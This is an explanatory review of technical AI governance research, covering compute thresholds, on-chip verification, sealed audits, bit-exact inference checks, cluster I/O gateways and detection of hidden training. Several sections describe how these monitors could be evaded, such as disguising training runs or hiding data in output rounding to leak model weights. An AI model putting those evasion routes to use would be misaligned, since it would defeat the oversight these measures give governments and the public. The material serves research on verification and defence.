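Casper and colleagues propose two exemptions. First, developers would not have to count the compute behind open resources that they obtained for free. Otherwise, a small firm that adapted an open model might have to report the compute a much larger company used to train it. Regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released in the previous six months or so, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model and restarting the count. The second exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers do not cut back on safety work to stay below the compute threshold. Developers could abuse this exemption, because much safety work also makes a model more useful, so they would have to provide a written justification that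 auditors can check.

The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, and call for regular updates and separate thresholds for cost and compute. Separate thresholds help because developers can trade cost for compute, for example by replacing human-written text, which is expensive but uses no compute, with cheaper machine-generated text, which uses a lot. The paper leaves the threshold values to lawmakers and acknowledges that detailed reports would burden companies and could leak secrets.

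Even if compute were counted perfectly, a fixed threshold would not be a reliable measure of danger. Training compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months, so more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, and a model can become more capable after training if it spends longer on each answer. A threshold can therefore include harmless models and miss dangerous ones, so compute is better used to decide which models to examine more closely than to judge how dangerous they are. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing standards every three or six months. The AI Act allows updates but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for making them automatically.

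### Evidence from the chip itself

All these counts come from the developer. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into or attached to AI chips that report or restrict the chips' use. They could supply evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. O'Gara and colleagues described four kinds in a spotlight talk, drawing on a 2024 meeting of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The table adds ratings from Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, published in April 2026. Its scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

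| Mechanism | What it would show or enforce | What it needs | Rating by Ansari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable training and inference | How much compute a run used, whether it was AI training, what data or tests it involved | Secure meters and signing keys | Recognising AI training: deployable if operators cooperate; metering on the chip and proof of data or tests: requires R&D |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | How many chips worked together, possibly with a cap | Secure chip identities, probably encrypted links | Limits built into chips: speculative |
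| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Trusted servers and a key that the owner cannot copy | Software version: near-term; tamper-resistant hardware: requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | That a chip runs at full speed only with a valid licence | A meter, protected memory and a way to slow the chip | Requires R&D |

Each chip would hold a private cryptographic key and share the matching public key with the verifier before training. A meter on the chip would count clock cycles or operations. After training, the chip would sign the count with its private key, and the verifier would use the public key to confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody changed it. In the earlier example, each of the 100,000 chips would report about 10^21 FLOP, and the verifier would add up the reports. A developer could halve the total by submitting reports from only half of its chips,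 so the verifier would also need to know which chips took part. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them.

Offline licensing adds enforcement through digital licences, each signed by a regulator and allowing one named chip a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature to prevent forgery, its own identity to prevent sharing, and the licence's serial number to prevent reuse. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. A licence for 10^20 FLOP would last a chip in the example about three days, so the regulator would have to issue roughly 35,000 licences a day for that one cluster. With larger licences, the regulator could issue fewer, but a smuggler could use a stolen chip for longer. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips, but its customers have less reason to bypass the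 restrictions than a state in an arms race would.

Tampering is the hardest technical problem. Chip security usually protects the owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues suggest enclosures that detect an intrusion and erase the keys, or even destroy the chip with a thin layer of reactive metal particles. The enclosure must also let out the heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts. Even a low rate of false alarms would disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

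Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof. To deter companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably break a single chip, but it could hardly break thousands, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering, as they do in nuclear verification. A backdoor that a state inserted at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

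Objections to surveillance are political as well as technical. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls, but fears about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues propose monitoring only large systems of high-performance chips, which few individuals could afford, and limiting what information leaves the chip. This addresses fears of mass surveillance better than it addresses the concerns of companies worried about trade secrets or countries that do not want a foreign government to be able to switch off their data centres. Ansari considers such remote disabling speculative for political reasons, even if engineers can build it.

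The ratings are least encouraging for international agreements. A government regulating its own companies can start with cloud billing records, identity checks on customers and software that recognises AI training. One such classifier reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody had tested it systematically against people trying to fool it. A treaty between rivals would rely more on meters in chips, proof of training and hardware off-switches, all of which still require research. Physical inspection also suits a treaty and is ready now, but it takes many people and cannot monitor a site continuously. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms in every new chip.

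Ansari based the ratings on published literature and did not survey experts, so secret or commercial work may be further ahead. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, reached the more hopeful conclusion that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by all parties, where they could run private computations. The assessments differ partly because this scheme can add equipment to existing sites without waiting for a new generation of chips.

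### An audit in which neither side shows its secrets

Existing processors may be enough to verify some claims. The developer of a closed model usually will not give an auditor the weights, and the auditor may not want to give the developer the test, because the developer could train the model to pass it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) place the weights and the test in a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier.

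The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. The sealed environment starts from publicly known software, creates a pair of keys and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of what it is running.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then send the weights and the test in encrypted form. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
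4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. It publishes a signed record that links the score to hashes of the model and the test.

A user can later connect to a model in another sealed environment, which compares the model's hash with the public record and does not run the model if they differ. Each answer then comes with evidence that the audited model produced it. The procedure would expose a company that had a careful model audited and sold a different one, and would also detect an accidental mix-up of versions.

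The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compressed the model because the sealed environment had limited memory and could not use a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The sealed audit was about 48 times as expensive as normal use and more than 100 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with sealed environments to reduce the extra cost to a factor of about five. Those available at the time could not protect a model spread over several chips, so they could not be used for the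 largest models.

The developer and the auditor no longer have to trust each other or the operator of the data centre, but both must trust the hardware's maker, Amazon. Repeating the audit on several makers' hardware would make a false score easier to notice, but a flaw in any one product could then reveal the weights or the test. Users must also trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen a good test, since an attestation proves only that the model got a certain score. If the developer submits a compressed version, users must assume that the full model behaves the same way, and the 7.5-point gap in the knowledge test is a reason for caution.

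Interest in such methods has continued. In May 2026 FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for more than 100 researchers on verifying AI development, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One of its main concerns was how to obtain trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to model weights.

### What a halt would require

The most far-reaching use of these tools would be to stop dangerous AI development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) asked what governments would need to do this. All three work at MIRI, and they think losing control of advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

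They list 35 measures in six groups: locating chips, controlling their manufacture, monitoring compute, monitoring developers in other ways, limiting the spread of models, and restricting research. Fifteen get a high grade for readiness, meaning no technological hurdle remains. Twelve get a medium grade and eight a low one. The low grades go to measures that lack working prototypes, such as hardware-enabled monitoring and models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. The grades do not account for political difficulty, so shutting down chip factories and tracking leading researchers get a high grade, as does inspecting data centres.

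Barnett and colleagues then compare five plans. Three come from other groups: a licensing regime with a 20-year ban on superintelligence, hardware-enforced limits on compute, and a deterrence system in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. The other two are their own. The "last-minute wake-up" begins with an emergency shutdown after AI has already caused serious harm, followed by worldwide monitoring of compute. The "chip production moratorium" stops the manufacture of new AI chips. This avoids much of the difficulty of checking what chips are doing, because rivals only have to confirm that large, fragile factories are idle. But it leaves existing chips in use, so it is less effective the later it starts.

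All five plans need substantial control over compute, and most depend on at least some technology with a low grade. Barnett and colleagues therefore want international tracking of chips to begin soon, before there are too many to find. If algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed to train dangerous models, monitoring data centres will not be enough, and governments might have to restrict research or even consumer computers. The objection to surveillance would then be much stronger than it is when monitoring covers a few hundred large sites. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require even more intrusive measures. Whether that justifies acting early depends on how likely one thinks such systems are and whether governments would give up their new powers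 afterwards.

They call their grades "preliminary best estimates". The judgments overlap with those in the 2026 taxonomy, which cites some of these grades, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Members of the same team have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. A forum post, *Is a pause enforceable?*, introduces a later comparison of eight proposals for treaties or off-switches. It suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

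## Seoul, July 2026: the second workshop

The workshop returned on Friday 10 July 2026 in Seoul, now called the Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research (TAIGR). ICML scheduled it from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and lists two organisers, Kevin Wei and Lisa Soder, who also helped organise the Vancouver workshop. The definition of the field stayed the same, and Soder and Wei gave evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples. The new initials distinguish the workshop from the other series called TAIG, which planned its 2026 workshop for late November in Hong Kong, according to EasyChair's *TAIG 2026*.

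### Winning a place

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) counts 24,661 papers submitted to ICML 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. Workshop proposals rose from about 150 to 247, for 44 places.

The two workshop chairs, Gergely Neu and Courtney Paquette, chose the workshops without outside reviewers. In the first round, one of them read each proposal and rejected it if, for example, most speakers had not confirmed, the schedule was unrealistic or the topic did not suit ICML. About 70 proposals passed this round, and the chairs thought all of them would have made great workshops. They then grouped proposals on similar topics, read them all again and chose the final list over several video calls. ICML published their account, in which they admit that some decisions reflected personal taste. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title and only a handful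 could get in, so a proposal on governance probably had less direct competition.

Accepting a returning team might prevent a new group from running a workshop on the same topic. The chairs decided on repeat workshops case by case. ICML's criteria included novelty, fit and potential impact, so the success of the Vancouver workshop did not guarantee a second edition.

MIRI, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, counts six of the Seoul papers as work of its governance team. All six concern ways for governments to restrict AI or check what developers are doing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that the spread of chips, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could make restrictions unworkable before governments decide they want them. Barnett repeats the Vancouver call for early chip tracking, also calls for verification technology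 and information-sharing between the United States and China, and considers the burden small. Much of the technical work would also be useful for agreements more modest than a halt.

### Why the order of additions matters

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed how an auditor can repeat a model's calculations and get exactly the same numbers. The paper won a best-paper award at the workshop, according to MIRI, Cankaya's employer.

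Inference means running a trained model. Suppose a data centre's owner declares that a certain model produced a certain answer. An auditor can rerun the model, but the numbers usually differ slightly, and the owner can attribute the difference to harmless noise. If the auditor accepts approximate matches, the owner could hide messages or extra work within the allowed differences.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers with a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. In double precision, a format with about 16 decimal digits, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 0. At that size, double precision can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds −10^16 + 1, which is odd, to −10^16. AI chips often use formats with far fewer digits. In the 16-bit format that Cankaya tested, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

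A chip splits a long sum into parts, adds them in parallel and then combines the results. The wiring fixes the order of addition at the lowest level. On Nvidia's A100, for instance, the smallest unit adds eight products to a running total. Above that level, software sets the order based on the size of the calculation. Servers usually process several users' requests in a batch, so one more request can change the last digits of everyone else's results.

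The same conditions produce the same order every time, so none of this is random. The only real randomness Cankaya found came from routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. These "atomic" additions occurred only in routines for certain compressed models. With Qwen 3 8B, switching to another routine removed the randomness.

To reproduce the numbers exactly, an auditor needs a record of:

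- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format in which the operator ran them
- how the operator divided the model among chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes often, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the server reads some prompts while writing answers to others, the record must also show each request's stage and the length of its text. To reproduce the words as well as the numbers behind them, the auditor also needs the settings and random seed the software used to choose each word.

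### The tests, and what an auditor can conclude

Cankaya ran two common, unmodified inference programs on rented Nvidia chips, usually with texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the listed conditions were the same, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different cards in different companies' data centres. The number of other users in a batch affected the results, but what they had written did not. *EigenAI* (2026) reports similar results for a separate system. Its outputs always matched between two machines with H100 chips and never matched between an A100 and an H100.

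An auditor who lacks the right chips therefore needs another method. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips, and compared its intermediate values with those of real chips running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For one of the two main kinds of block in the model, the values matched exactly on four types of chip. For the more complex kind, which handles attention, all 71 million values compared on an A100 matched. The main exception was an H100 processing a text of 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the values at one stage differed because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine. These differences disappeared for texts of 250 tokens or more.

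The auditor can check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, regardless of the total number of records. Cankaya estimates that checking this many texts of average length each day would keep about three server processors busy, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitating the rounding. Ten times as many checks on much longer texts could require thousands of processors.

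An exact match is strong evidence that the declared model, input and set-up produced the declared output. A mismatch shows that something in the record is wrong, but the auditor still has to find out what. An unreported request in a batch would often, but not always, cause a mismatch. When the models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has written routines for its V4 model that make results independent of batch size in general. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines whose results reveal the batch size.

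Sampling the records cannot catch a calculation that the owner left out of them, and a match does not mean that the calculation was allowed. The experiments covered inference on Nvidia chips, while training involves more operations that may use atomic additions. The imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each token. These include most of the leading systems, although most of the mixture-of-experts models tested on real chips gave repeatable results. The auditor also needs the weights, so a developer would probably insist that the check take place in a secure facility.

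### Recording what enters and leaves

Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would make omissions harder by putting a gateway on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. MIRI counts the paper among its six, but the team lists other affiliations, including SaferAI and the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab.

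The gateway would process outgoing traffic in four steps:

1. It replaces technical fields in which the owner could hide a message, such as connection numbers, with random values. The owner and the auditor each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. It releases data on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries less information.
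3. It computes hashes of the content and sends only these short codes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the auditor receives.
4. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes. The owner sends the original data to a secure facility, which checks that they match and repeats the calculations.

The owner and the auditor can each observe the parts that the other controls, so they don't need a processor that both trust. This avoids the risk of a backdoor inserted at the factory.

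An owner could still leak data through some channels. If the check on outputs tolerates rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Requiring outputs to be reproduced exactly could prevent most of this leakage. An owner could also send data by faking hardware failures, but only about a thousand bits a day.

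Nobody has built the gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. A working gateway would make it harder to get the results of secret calculations out of the cluster, but it would not stop the calculations themselves. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the cluster had no other connection.

### Recognising training by its power use

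A regulator may only want to know whether a chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to determine this from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings do not reveal the model or its data, and collecting them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip's work.

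They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing. The classifier combines 400 decision trees, each of which uses features of the readings over a short period. Energy is one useful clue, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. The extra computation is needed to work out how to change the weights.

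Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. Its accuracy was 98.2% overall and averaged 95.2% on kinds of disguise missing from its training data. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training spread over several chips. The hardest test assumed an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings. When such an evader used unfamiliar disguises, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the disguised training.

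It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted work. If 10,000 chips were doing only permitted work, it would raise about 300 false alarms every half minute. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more training. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, far fewer than a leading developer's cluster.

The bigger weakness is that the chip's owner could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware of the kind discussed in Vancouver, which would have to protect the readings, the connection to the regulator and the monitoring software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, later tested a probe that belongs to the auditor. They clamped it around the power cable of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work. Using the probe's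 readings, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models.

They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They trained their detector on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the other. Adding a rule based on a brief dip in power raised that to at least 98%. These results came from a single chip, and an auditor would need physical access to each site. Still, another team using a different instrument also found that training leaves a recognisable physical trace.

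### Training across many small sites

Monitoring chips is useful only if regulators know where the chips are. The Vancouver paper on distributed training described the risks but did not estimate how large a training run a developer could complete using only small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates this with a simulation based on published experiments. In the simulation, a rich developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware at sites too small to require registration, though costs would rise steeply with the size of the run. Nobody has trained a model this way at the largest scale, so the estimates depend on extrapolation.

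Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and using forensic accounting. Rahman also recommends that registration rules be based on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Those measures would make a large secret project risky even if no single site attracted attention.

Ansari, who does not write for MIRI, also warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The taxonomy cites a more sceptical researcher, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Rahman's measures need less control because they also target purchases and people, but they could only make detection more likely.

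### Verifying limits on research

Barnett and colleagues had noted in Vancouver that a lasting halt might also have to cover research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check or support compliance but does not decide which research governments should ban.

| Target | Number | Examples | A precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants | The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010 |
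| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans | US nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what users ask models to do | Cloud companies offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Protecting algorithms, preventing the release of models that can do AI research | US law makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default |

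Small experiments are a major difficulty. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret project might eventually want to use a big, monitored cluster. Inspectors could then check whether the training there used unfamiliar methods. They could not check a large data centre unknown to them, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

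Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be most useful for detecting secret projects. In declared organisations, automated reviews could pass only suspicious findings to a human. If AI systems could do research themselves, secret projects would be harder to detect, because far fewer people would need to know about them and copies of a model are easier to hide than a team of scientists. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

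The list also includes employee surveillance, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could use some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that some may prove undesirable on closer study. Much would depend on how an agreement defined the forbidden research, since inspectors could check a ban on all new training far more easily than a ban on certain ideas.

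### When governments are the users

Most of these proposals treat governments as overseers. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, another Seoul workshop paper, by Charles Pozniak and Jeba Sania of Harvard's Belfer Center, considers governments that use AI themselves, in diplomacy, sanctions or war. Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Most of those dealt with assessment, while the other capacities in the Open Problems agenda, such as access and verification, received little attention.

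Pozniak and Sania give three reasons why ordinary tests work badly in foreign policy. The possible moves are almost unlimited, governments hide what they want and know, and people disagree about what counts as success. Nobody can replay a crisis to see whether different advice would have prevented a war. The pair suggest dividing the work into small tasks that evaluators can test, and having people combine the results. For instance, a foreign ministry could check how accurately a model summarises a draft treaty, but leave officials to decide whether to sign it.

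The search covered public work from 2018 to April 2026, so it could not count tests that governments keep secret. This secrecy is part of the problem the paper describes. Outside researchers may know least about the systems whose mistakes would matter most, because governments have reasons to hide how they use AI and their suppliers have commercial reasons to say little.
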